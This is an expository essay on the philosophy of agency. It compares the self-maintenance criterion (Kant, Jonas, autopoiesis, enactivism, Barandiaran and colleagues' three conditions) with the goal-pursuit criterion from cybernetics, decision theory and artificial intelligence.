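# Self-maintenance and goal pursuit as criteria of agency

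## What are the two ways of defining an agent, and where do they come from?

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about what more it takes to be an agent. Under the self-maintenance criterion, an agent must sustain its own organisation partly through its own actions, as a living cell does. This criterion comes from theoretical biology and from enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind that traces cognition to how organisms keep themselves alive. Under the goal-pursuit criterion, a system's behaviour need only fit the description of choosing actions that promote a goal. This criterion comes from cybernetics, decision theory and artificial intelligence.

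Four examples help compare the two definitions. A bacterium in a sugar gradient tumbles at random until it finds a direction in which the concentration rises, then swims straight. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A chess engine searches possible continuations of a game and plays the move with the highest score. A person with a toothache decides to see a dentist and goes. We can ask whether each system pursues a goal and whether that goal is its own. The goal-pursuit criterion uses only the first question. Defenders of the self-maintenance criterion think the second matters at least as much, because someone else chooses a thermostat's target temperature, while a bacterium seeks sugar without anyone having chosen that goal for it.

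A system is any collection of parts or processes that someone singles out for study, and its environment is whatever else affects it or is affected by it. One point in dispute is whether some systems draw this boundary themselves. An event is anything that happens, and an action is something a system does. Someone who jumps off a wall acts, but someone who is pushed off it does not, though both fall in the same way. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that people speak only metaphorically when they say that the sun rises. A goal is a state of affairs toward which a system directs its behaviour, and a norm is a standard by which behaviour can succeed or fail. A norm can apply to a system that has no goal. For example, a clock that loses ten minutes a day fails by its owner's standard, but it does not direct its behaviour toward anything.

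### Organisms as natural purposes

The self-maintenance criterion goes back to a puzzle about organisms that Immanuel Kant set out in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). In a watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel makes another, and a watch that loses a part does not grow a new one. A tree's leaves, by contrast, feed the branches that grew them, and the tree can heal some of its injuries. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, by which he meant that it is both cause and effect of itself, and that each of its parts exists through the other parts as well as for their sake. The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of the whole, but only because a watchmaker put them there.

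Kant held that human beings cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but he did not conclude that organisms really have purposes. He thought human judgement could not settle whether mechanism alone would explain them. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, call this an unstable middle position. Most later biologists came to hold that organisms only behave as if they had purposes and that natural selection explains the appearance, which they call "teleonomy". Weber and Varela instead argue for intrinsic teleology, meaning purposes that belong to the organism itself, and they distinguish this from the appearance of design that concerned Darwin. Selection may explain how a finch got its beak without settling whether the finch is striving for anything. They admit that Kant can be read in other ways, and both German romantic philosophers of nature and strict physicalists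 claimed him as an ancestor.

Their main philosophical ally is Hans Jonas, who from the early 1950s built an account of the organism on metabolism. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping its matter, an organism persists only by exchanging its matter for new matter. Jonas saw freedom in this, because the organism's form does not depend on any particular molecules, and necessity, because the organism must keep finding new ones or die. In a 1968 essay that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, he argued that an artefact counts as the same thing over time because people remember it and continue to treat it as the same, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

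In physics terms, Jonas's organism is a far-from-equilibrium system. An isolated system settles into equilibrium, where differences of temperature and concentration have evened out and nothing further changes. A far-from-equilibrium system avoids this because energy or matter keeps flowing through it. A candle flame is also such a system, so this property alone doesn't distinguish living things. Jonas's case also relies a good deal on what it is like to be alive, and he offered no mechanism. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed one.

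### Autopoiesis and the 1974 model

Their term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, names the organisation of a system, such as a cell, that continually produces its own components and boundary. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, define it by two conditions on a network of processes that produce components. The components must take part in the same network that produced them, and they must make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the enzymes that drive those reactions, and also the membrane that holds them together. The opposite is allopoiesis, in which a system produces something other than itself. A car factory is one example. The 1974 paper gives a subtler one, the ribosome, which is the cell's protein-making machinery. A ribosome contains proteins that other ribosomes made, but its own operation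 does not produce it.

The definition deliberately leaves out reproduction, because something must already exist as an organised unit before it can reproduce. A sterile mule, for example, cannot reproduce but is as much alive as a horse.

To show the idea at work in something simpler than any known cell, Varela, Maturana and Uribe built a computer simulation with three sorts of particle on a two-dimensional grid. Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes its rules as chemical reactions, with S for substrate, K for catalyst and L for link:

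- composition: K + 2S → K + L
- concatenation: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁
- disintegration: L → 2S

At the start, substrate particles fill the grid except for one or a few catalysts. Particles move at random. When two substrate particles lie side by side next to a catalyst, they fuse into one link, leaving a hole that more substrate can drift into. Links bond with neighbouring links and then stop moving. Each link forms at most two bonds, never at an angle sharper than 90 degrees, so the links make unbranched chains. Occasionally a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst.

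Substrate can pass through a single thickness of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. Raw material therefore keeps entering the ring, the catalyst keeps turning it into links, and the new links stay inside. Every link, free or bonded, has the same small chance of decaying at each step. When a link in the ring decays, it leaves a gap, and a free link inside may drift into the gap and bond there. The ring lasts as long as repair keeps pace with decay. A ring with any space inside it needs roughly ten links, and no viable structure forms unless the chance of decay is below about 0.01 per step. If someone stopped the program with the ring intact, the particles would keep their arrangement, but the 1974 paper classes the result as a crystal, because autopoiesis consists in the continuing production and not in the shape alone.

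The published rules were incomplete. McMullin and Varela, in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, report that their rebuilt model needed one more rule, "chain-based bond inhibition", which they found only by examining unpublished source code for an early version. The rule prevents free links beside an existing chain from bonding with one another. Without it, the links inside the ring join up, stop moving, and can no longer mend gaps. The correction does not change the definition of autopoiesis, but it shows that the self-repair depended on a very particular property of the parts and that nobody could have reproduced it from the 1974 text alone.

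The catalyst is also a problem, because it never decays and nothing in the network makes it, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes. The 1974 paper ends with a six-step key for deciding whether something is autopoietic. The last step allows permanent components that the network does not produce, as long as they are needed to produce other components. An earlier step is stricter about the boundary, which must result from interactions among its own components. If an investigator has to draw it, the system fails the test. Enactivists have kept this requirement ever since.

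### From autopoiesis to autonomy

Autopoiesis concerns parts that produce one another. Nerve cells do not produce one another, but the activity of each depends on the activity of others, which seemed to Varela to follow the same circular logic. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela (1979) called the wider concept that covers both cases autonomy. The processes in an autonomous system depend on one another for their generation and for their realisation as a network, they constitute the system as a unit in whatever domain they exist, and they determine which interactions with the environment are possible for it. Unlike in autopoiesis, the domain need not be chemical. Varela applied the concept to nervous systems and immune networks and hinted that it might extend to conversations. According to the *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, he called its opposite, control from outside, "allonomy".

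Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, turn the definition into a procedure. An investigator picks out some processes and interferes with them one at a time. Interfering with one process may only alter another, as when turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature of the room, or it may stop the other process, as when unplugging the air conditioning ends temperature regulation. When a process stops, the investigator draws an arrow to it from the process she disturbed. A set of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow arriving from another member of the set and an arrow leaving for another member. A cell meets this condition because its membrane keeps the catalysts of metabolism from drifting apart, and metabolism supplies the material that repairs the membrane. A closed system can still depend on things outside it, as a plant depends on the sun, which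 does not depend on the plant. The investigator's interests decide which processes she examines, but not whether the arrows form a loop.

Closure alone is too broad a criterion. In a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state according to the states of their neighbours, a patch of squares may hold one another in an unchanging state, which is also a loop of mutual dependence. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, the condition of a system that will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps counteracting decay. All material things eventually decay, so Di Paolo and Thompson specify that each process in the network must stop or run down once it loses the network's support, even if it has other support.

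By that standard, the 1974 model is a doubtful case. If the ring dissolves, the catalyst keeps making links as it did before the ring formed. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) offers a way to describe this difficulty by distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Its toy example is a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the cellular automaton Game of Life. Each type of fragility depends on which features an investigator builds into the system's definition and which have to emerge, because only emergent features can disintegrate without upkeep. In the 1974 model, the ring emerges, but the catalyst's permanence is built in.

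Precariousness also connects self-maintenance with action. The parts of a precarious system are always breaking down, so the system needs a continuing supply of energy and matter, which it can get only by interacting with its surroundings. Some of these interactions help it persist and others harm it. Enactivists conclude that an organism has a stake in what happens to it. Barandiaran and colleagues built on this claim to define agency by the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

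### Purpose as feedback, utility and the artificial agent

The goal-pursuit criterion grew out of engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. This work led to an essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering describes the essay as central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

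In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) propose studying any object by relating its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) to its input (the outside events that modify it). The method leaves out the object's internal organisation, an omission they call fundamental. This contrasts sharply with autopoiesis, which is solely a kind of internal organisation.

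In this scheme, behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because the movement of its hands has no final condition. A torpedo that homes in on its target behaves purposefully through negative feedback, which means that its remaining distance from the target continually corrects its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in their sense, because it is over too quickly for any signal from the frog to correct it. Their account avoids the old objection that teleology requires a cause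 in the future, because the object's present distance from the goal is what corrects its behaviour.

They grant that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend the concept as useful. Their most striking example is a patient with disease of the cerebellum. When he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots in the same way, each correction larger than the last. They suggest that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. They report no measurements to support this analogy, but it shows how one description can cover both a nervous system and a machine. They conclude that organisms and machines share the same broad classes of behaviour, and that nobody had yet found a qualitative difference that would require separate methods for studying them.

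A torpedo has one target. Most choices involve several possible outcomes, some better than others, and uncertainty about which will follow. Decision theory handles this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the chooser prefers. The expected utility of an action a is the average of these numbers weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose a chess engine scores a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A move that forces a draw has an expected utility of 0.5. A risky move that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has 0.6, and an engine that maximises expected utility plays it. A rule that assigns an action to every situation the system may meet is a policy. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater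 on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and change nothing in between.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its standard foundation in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). They set out conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function, and the preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit. The theorem implies nothing about whether the person calculates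 or where the preferences came from.

Researchers in artificial intelligence added a body and an environment to this picture of choice. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This definition does not mention goals. They enter with the textbook's notion of a rational agent, whose actions do as well as it can expect by some measure of performance, usually one chosen by the designer. Barandiaran and colleagues collect several rival definitions from the same period. For Pattie Maes an agent "tries to fulfill a set of goals", and for Randall Beer the goals may be "internal or external". Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, however, require that a system pursue "its own agenda", and Stuart Kauffman that it act "on its own behalf". These definitions disagree over whether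 the goals must be the system's own, and none of them explains what would make them so. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, belongs with the definitions that do not require the goals to be the system's own.

### Maturana against purposes

Maturana and Varela, who introduced the concept of autopoiesis, denied that living things have purposes. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana wrote that a living system is not goal-directed, and a chapter he wrote with Varela for the same book concludes that living systems "are purposeless systems". They argued that purpose belongs to an observer's description. The observer sees an earlier and a later state of a system together, places the system in some wider context, and calls the later state its aim. The system itself only passes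 from one state to the next. Maturana compares the organism to a pilot who flies on instruments alone. When friends congratulate the pilot on a perfect landing in the dark, he is puzzled, because all he did was keep some readings within their limits.

The two sides would interpret Battle's work with the 1974 model differently. In his version, where particles move in continuous space, the average number of links was 17.56 when links could not bond and 12.46 when they could and a boundary formed. In a simplified numerical version with a boundary, the number of links settled at about 6.6 for every starting amount of substrate he tried. Battle interprets this stability as an internally set goal, which applies the cybernetic idea of purpose to an autopoietic system. Maturana could accept these results and still say that the goal exists only in Battle's description. Either way, the stability is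 not very surprising, because Battle built into the simplified version both the boundary and a rule that diffusion across it slows as links increase.

Varela changed his mind, and by 2002 he and Weber were describing organisms as "subjects having purposes". Enactivists have followed him. Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue in *Living Systems* that the theory enactivists inherited from Maturana does not support this step. Part of the problem is that the enactivist Evan Thompson uses "autonomy" to mean both closure and self-determination. He contrasts a cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. For Maturana, however, every physical system responds in the way its structure determines. Pressing the button on a tape recorder triggers a response, but the recorder's construction determines what that response is, so self-determination of this sort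 does not distinguish a cell from a tape recorder.

The remaining possible basis for purpose is closure. Thompson's favourite example is a bacterium in a sugar gradient. How it moves depends on what it senses, what it senses depends on how it moves, and sugar is food only in relation to its metabolism. Thompson infers that the bacterium has a perspective from which sugar matters. Villalobos and Ward reply that a loop has no beginning, end or direction. The organism and the environment are both parts of the sensorimotor loop, and nothing in the loop's dynamics makes one the goal of the other. The fact that the bacterium responds to only some features of its surroundings doesn't give it a purpose either. A candle flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, but nobody thinks it values oxygen. If neither closure nor selective response implies a purpose, enactivists need to explain why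 the two together would.

The objection is strong against the argument it addresses, which is about sensorimotor loops. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but leave it aside, and they do not discuss precariousness. Adaptivity is the capacity of some autonomous systems to regulate themselves according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for their survival. Di Paolo and Thompson base their case on adaptivity and precariousness. On their account, the loop acquires a direction because it can fail and because an adaptive system responds to approaching failure.

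## What do individuality, interactional asymmetry and self-produced norms require?

Barandiaran and colleagues built their definition from scratch because they found most earlier ones incomplete. A definition that mentions sensing, acting or goals must also define those words, since anyone unsure what an agent is will be equally unsure what counts as an action. They looked for a description that nobody in the field would dispute and settled on a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within a specific environment.

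Barandiaran and colleagues derive their three conditions from this description. The system must be distinct from its surroundings (individuality), it must be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry), and what it does must be able to succeed or fail by some norm (normativity). Someone who prefers the goal-pursuit criterion could accept all three, because a designer can mark off the system and supply the norm. They would disagree with Barandiaran and colleagues' further requirement that the system mark itself off and supply its own norm.

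Their evidence is mostly ordinary usage. They argue that people don't call something an "action" when any one of the conditions is missing. They also find it very hard to imagine a system that meets all three conditions but is not an agent. This argument depends on its examples, some of which are less clear than others.

### Individuality

An observer can treat almost anything as a system. The pen, paper, lamp and computer on a desk form a "workplace" only for the person who works there, because no force or process holds them together. The solar system and a clock have more unity, since gravity holds the planets around the sun and metal fittings hold the clock together. Barandiaran and colleagues still deny that either is an individual, because what counts as part of the clock depends on what someone uses it for. They think researchers usually call a robot an agent on equally weak grounds,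 namely that its parts move as one piece and an observer or designer judges that the whole performs well.

A cell's reactions and membrane depend on each other, and this mutual dependence determines which processes belong to the cell, so no observer has to draw the boundary. It also determines what matters in the surroundings, since a chemical is relevant to the cell only if it can affect those reactions or if they need it. Barandiaran and colleagues add that leaving the boundary to an observer leads to a regress, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to draw its boundary.

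The sun is not part of the plants that need it, because it does not depend on them. Things that organisms build are harder to classify. A beaver relies on its dam, and the dam falls apart unless the beaver keeps mending it. Each depends on the other, so the dam seems to be part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave this question open for both tools and niche construction, in which organisms reshape their surroundings.

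### Interactional asymmetry

Every system that needs a flow of matter or energy is coupled to its environment, meaning the state of each affects how the other changes. This relation is physically symmetrical. A bacterium and the water around it, for example, push on each other. So if only the bacterium acts, something other than the coupling must distinguish it from the water.

Interactional asymmetry could be defined by which side supplies the energy. A cell that pumps ions (charged atoms) across its membrane supplies the energy itself, whereas a cell that swells and bursts because water has flooded in does not. Rosenblueth and colleagues used a similar test for active behaviour. A gliding bird is a problem for this criterion, because it is flying somewhere even though the wind carries it and it contributes only slight movements of its wings. Calling those movements the real cause of the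 flight abandons the criterion, since they supply little of the energy.

Another candidate is statistical influence. If changes inside a system regularly come before changes in its surroundings and help to predict them, the system may be the source of the interaction. Such measures usually assume that the statistics of the data stay stable over time and that the interactions are close to linear, and many organisms meet neither assumption. Barandiaran and colleagues also compare someone who dives off a cliff into the sea with someone who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance govern both bodies for nearly the whole descent. The two cases differ in a split second at the top, and a statistical measure would probably not detect this difference without recordings of many almost identical dives and falls.

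They therefore give up on causation and adopt a weaker notion, modulation. They express it in three equations, in which S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how the two interact:

- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), for an interval T, where p belongs to Q

The first equation gives the rate at which the agent's state changes, which depends on its own state, the environment's state and the background conditions. The second gives the same for the environment. These two equations are symmetrical and would describe any pair of coupled systems, including two pendulums joined by a spring. The third sets the agent apart because it describes a limited time during which the agent's own state changes p, one of the background conditions.

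While the diver stands on the cliff, the solid ground under her feet is one of the conditions in Q. Her muscle movements, which are changes in S, remove that condition, and the first two equations then describe a body in free fall. The person who slips also loses the ground, but nothing in his own state caused the change. The diver's movements would produce only a hop in the middle of a field, so what someone does depends on the circumstances as well as on the body.

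An agent must modulate its coupling systematically and repeatedly, but not constantly, and in extreme cases it is enough that it can break off an interaction. A gliding bird therefore meets the requirement, even though it adjusts its wings only now and then and is otherwise carried by the wind. The environment can also change p by accident, as when part of the cliff crumbles, but Barandiaran and colleagues hold that it typically does not.

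### Normativity and the five cases

A system could satisfy both individuality and interactional asymmetry and still not act. Parkinson's disease causes tremors that originate in the patient's body, but we don't normally count them as things the patient does. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a tremor lacks a norm. An agent can fail to meet a norm, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of motion. They call it "regulation" when a system modulates its coupling with its environment to meet a norm. For simple agents, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably.

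They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

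The gas meets none of the requirements because only the walls of its container give it a shape. In passive osmosis, water crosses a membrane because of a difference in concentration. The cell's organisation does nothing to bring this about, even when the result is good for the cell. The kitten also benefits without acting, since it needs to stay within a certain temperature range but its mother is the one who moves closer. A patient undergoing surgery is in the same position. Only the bacterium, which swims by chemotaxis (movement guided by chemical concentrations), both needs the result and regulates the interaction that brings it about.

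The normativity column applies its standard inconsistently. The tremor fails because it is not directed at any norm that the body generates. Osmosis is not directed at anything either, but it passes if the outcome happens to suit the cell. To distinguish regulation from luck, a norm must guide the process, not merely apply to its outcome. If the column required this in every case, osmosis and the kitten's warming would fail too. The overall verdicts would not change, but normativity and interactional asymmetry would no longer look like independent conditions.

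The tremor arguably fails the asymmetry condition too. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent drives itself as a whole and that no isolated internal mechanism drives it, but such a mechanism seems to cause the tremor. They count the tremor as passing because the person's body supplies the energy and the movement, though they had just judged that kind of evidence insufficient.

McGann's *Situated Agency* accepts the three conditions but argues that they do not confine norms to the inside of the agent. A tailor's cut can be good or bad because of the fabric, the customs of the trade and the coming season's fashions, none of which is wholly inside the tailor. McGann concludes that agency arises in the situation that contains the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues had already allowed that social norms may originate outside the individual, provided that the individual takes on the norm, acts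 by it and is affected by success or failure. A tailor who misjudges the fashion, for example, loses customers and perhaps her reputation. This reply is sensible, but it weakens the requirement that norms be self-produced, because an agent may now adopt a norm that others made as long as it has something at stake in meeting it.

### The generative definition

The three conditions describe what an agent is like. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to specify an organisation that would produce these features, and they call the result a generative definition. Under this definition, a system S is an agent for a coupling C with an environment E if and only if it meets two requirements, each with further clauses.

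1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - 1.1. S is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Any of them would tend to run down if isolated from the network.
   - 1.2. E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - 1.3. S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
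2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - 2.1. Modulation is a change, dependent on S, in the constraints that determine the coupling.
   - 2.2. The modulation is adaptive if the change in C contributes to maintaining some of the processes that constitute S.

Individuality follows from clause 1.1, because the pattern of mutual dependence determines which processes are in the system. Normativity follows from 1.1 and 1.3 together. The precarious processes continue only under certain conditions, such as enough sugar in the water, and these conditions set a standard by which a change can be better or worse for the bacterium. Clause 2.1 supplies the modulation that asymmetry requires, and clause 2.2 links the modulation to this standard. The bacterium changes how much sugar it meets by changing how it swims, and the sugar feeds the reactions that build the parts it swims with.

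The definition makes agency relative to a particular coupling between a system and its environment. A woman with Parkinson's disease is an agent with respect to her walk to the shops but not with respect to the shaking of her hand, and we don't have to decide whether she is an agent in general. The definition is also not circular, because none of its terms presupposes the idea of an agent. An agent need not have a metabolism, because the definition isn't limited to chemical processes. The processes could be reactions, tissues, large-scale patterns of brain activity or social habits.

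Two clauses need a generous reading. Clause 1.2 seems to leave the sun out of a plant's environment, because the plant does not affect the sun, although it does affect the light that reaches its leaves. Clause 2.2 causes a more serious problem. If a modulation is adaptive only when it contributes to maintenance, then a bacterium that swims towards a chemical it mistakes for food is not an agent with respect to that swim. But the normativity condition is meant to allow for failure. The definition works better if "contributes" describes what such modulations generally do, so that a particular one can fail. An investigator would then need a record of many swims, or knowledge of the mechanism, to classify any one of them.

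Barandiaran and colleagues infer that life is sufficient for agency, but they show only that the definition covers living things whose conditions require them to regulate their interactions. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) discuss an organism that doesn't live in such conditions, *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium found inside certain insects. The insect's tissue supplies it with energy and materials under almost constant conditions, and the bacterium's mechanisms for adapting to change have largely degenerated. They regard it as fully alive but as neither adaptive nor an agent in its interactions. If they are right, most organisms are agents, but some that live in very sheltered places are not.

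### Does the ban on a central controller exclude nervous systems?

A footnote to the definition adds that the modulation must be emergent, a requirement the clauses leave implicit. By this, Barandiaran and colleagues mean that one cannot attribute the modulation to a subsystem in charge of regulation, "a kind of central controller". They reason that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the agent's current state, acts on the rest of the system as an outside constraint would. Even if such a controller were inside the agent, its norm would not be the agent's own.

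If the footnote excluded every specialised regulator, it would exclude every animal with a nervous system, since brains regulate behaviour. It would also exclude the one case in the table that counts as an agent. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity always needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the processes it regulates, because whatever detects and corrects a dangerous trend must differ from the thing in danger. Their example is *Escherichia coli*, the usual bacterium in discussions of chemotaxis. It compares the concentration of an attractant at successive moments and changes how often its flagella (the filaments that propel it) reverse their rotation. The chemical pathways that do this are not part of the network that builds the cell, so they too are a specialised regulator.

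The reason behind the footnote supports a narrower ban, on regulators whose norms are fixed and insensitive to the rest of the system. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the bacterium's sensorimotor subsystem as specialised yet modulated by metabolism. Nervous systems fit a similar description. According to Barandiaran and Moreno, metabolism builds and feeds the neurons but does not determine how they fire, and other neurons and the animal's interaction with its surroundings predict a neuron's activity better than its own metabolism does. This independence is only local, because hunger, pain and pleasure change the activity of the whole nervous system, and the behaviour it produces must satisfy the body's needs in the long run.

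The ban does not exclude nervous systems in general, but it may exclude some individual mechanisms. The human brain holds body temperature near 37 degrees, which looks like a fixed target, although it rises during a fever. A knee jerk depends even less on the rest of the person. Barandiaran and colleagues ask how to treat a reflex that benefits an organism but operates independently of its other parts, and they leave the question open. The footnote does not specify how sensitive a regulator must be before its norm counts as the agent's own.

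### The gaps that the definition leaves

The most serious gap affects the third equation. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a parameter that the agent modulates or as another variable in the coupling. In the example of the diver, they treat contact with the ground as a background condition that the jump removes. A programmer simulating the same dive might instead model the ground as a force that pushes up on the feet while they touch it. The jump then changes the variables of the first two equations but no parameter, so the asymmetry disappears from the model even though the dive is the same.

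They have a partial defence, which is that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are non-holonomic. This means roughly that no equation relating the positions of things can express them. They argue that for such constraints, turning the parameter into a variable is not enough to restore the symmetry. But the programmer's force needs no such equation, and the defence covers only some of the things an agent may modulate. This matters a good deal for a theory that rejects boundaries drawn by observers, because if the modeller's choice of variables decides whether a system is the source of an interaction, the definition still depends on an observer.

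One proposed repair is to say that an interaction belongs to the agent if the mechanism that produces it is more complex than the coupling it sustains. Barandiaran and Moreno had already suggested something similar. By "more complex" they mean that the agent's internal variables are more differentiated in function, and better integrated, than the environmental variables involved in the interaction. This works for a bacterium in sugar water but less well for a rabbit running from a fox, because the fox is the relevant part of the rabbit's environment and is at least as complex as the rabbit.

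Barandiaran and colleagues' definition also leaves open how a system that has norms could respond to them. The norms come from the way all the system's processes depend on one another, and it is not obvious how any part could detect a fact about the whole. They raise this question themselves. They also say that a finished definition would let an investigator take a model with unlabelled variables and work out almost automatically where the system ends, what norms it has, and whether it is acting. Their definition falls well short of that, and they offer it as a proposal to revise as results come in.

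They still draw practical conclusions from it. A loop between sensors and motors is not enough for agency. In a model of an agent, what the system does should benefit or harm it in a way that affects whether it can continue. A system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. This last conclusion rules out many systems that decision theorists and AI researchers call agents. It relies on normativity alone, so the trouble with the third equation does not weaken it.

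### The metabolic view

In 2000, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno proposed a stricter version of the criterion, in which a minimal agent is a chemical system that actively constrains its own boundary conditions to maintain itself. Roboticists often call a machine autonomous if it operates in the real world without an external power supply. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* contrasts this usage with a deeper sense of autonomy, self-maintenance, which it credits Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno with developing for the most basic systems.

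In Barandiaran and Moreno's account of the metabolic view, an autonomous system has constructive processes, which continually produce it, and interactive processes, which control the flow of matter and energy across its boundary. The two depend on each other. For example, a cell's metabolism powers an ion pump, which moves ions out of the cell against their natural direction of flow. This keeps concentrations inside the cell at the levels its reactions need, and those reactions produce the membrane that holds the pump. Maturana and Varela treated the environment mainly as a source of disturbances for which the system compensates. On the metabolic view, by contrast, the system needs an inflow of matter and energy from the start, and it has to act in order to exist.

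Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) hold that acting and self-construction are only conceptually distinct in the simplest agents, because sensing and moving consist of the same kinds of material transformation as the rest of metabolism. Acting and self-construction begin to separate only in a particular line of evolution, connected with increasing size.

The view also allows finer distinctions than the table of five cases. Barandiaran and Moreno count ion pumping as a minimal form of agency because it is an active exchange with the environment that helps the cell persist. When *E. coli* runs short of glucose and finds lactose, it switches on the genes for digesting lactose. Barandiaran and Moreno call this response adaptive but not agency, since the changes are mainly internal. Chemotaxis is both adaptive and a form of agency, because the bacterium changes its situation and then responds to the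 change.

In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the question of what the simplest known agent is from the question of what the simplest possible agent would be. The metabolic view and the 2009 definition both answer the second question, but only the metabolic view requires chemistry. An advantage of this requirement is that whether a cell uses energy to constrain a flow depends less on the modeller's choice of variables than whether it modulates a parameter does. But the requirement also means that nothing without a metabolism can be an agent, however well it sustains itself in other ways. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected it because they wanted to leave room for agency that arises from habits or patterns of brain activity.

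### Barandiaran's restatement of 2025

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, keeps the three conditions but renames the second "causal asymmetry". This is a substantive change because the 2009 paper used modulation to avoid claims about causes. He also reintroduces energy, now treating a system's capacity to channel energy into work, and to use that work to rebuild the structures that do the channelling, as fundamental to acting at the metabolic level. This brings him closer to Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno on simple agents, though he still allows for other forms of agency and does not revisit the example of the gliding bird.

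Barandiaran approaches agency by asking how things persist. A rock lasts because physical forces hold it together, and it does no work when left to itself. A tornado, like a candle flame, is a far-from-equilibrium system, and its overall pattern helps to keep the air moving in that pattern. Barandiaran grants that a tornado has a rudimentary identity and is a genuine source of change in its surroundings, but it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. Chemical networks can go further, because different molecules can help maintain the network in different ways. Once such a network has a membrane and controls what passes through it, Barandiaran counts it as a minimal candidate for agency. He sets robots aside because they depend on people for their design and continued existence.

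Barandiaran also argues that agents are causes in their own right. A whisper carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of energy and may set millions of people travelling, whereas pushing the same people would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. He thinks this difference calls for explanation in terms of reasons. The difference does show that the whisper cannot be supplying the energy for the movement. But a spark that blows up a gunpowder store does not supply the energy of the explosion either, and we can explain the explosion without appealing to reasons.

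In a better argument, Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh, who holds that in a mechanism the effect depends on the cause, while in a goal-directed system the means depend on the goal. When its starting conditions vary, such a system finds different means to the same goal. A homing torpedo also passes this test, so Barandiaran adds that in an organism a metabolic organisation produces and selects the means. This addition separates his position from the goal-pursuit criterion.

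Barandiaran uses a flour sieve to explain how a whole can be a cause. To explain why fine grains end up below the sieve and coarse ones above, we need to know the size of the holes but hardly anything about each grain's path. The sieve selects among movements it did not produce. Barandiaran argues that an organism's whole organisation similarly selects among the small fluctuations of its parts, and that anyone who ignored this organisation would have to compute the whole universe to predict what the organism will do next. He concedes that the organisation is nothing more than all the parts and their relations. His case for treating it as a cause therefore depends on its usefulness for explanation and prediction. Defenders of the goal-pursuit criterion appeal to the same usefulness when they describe a system by its goals.

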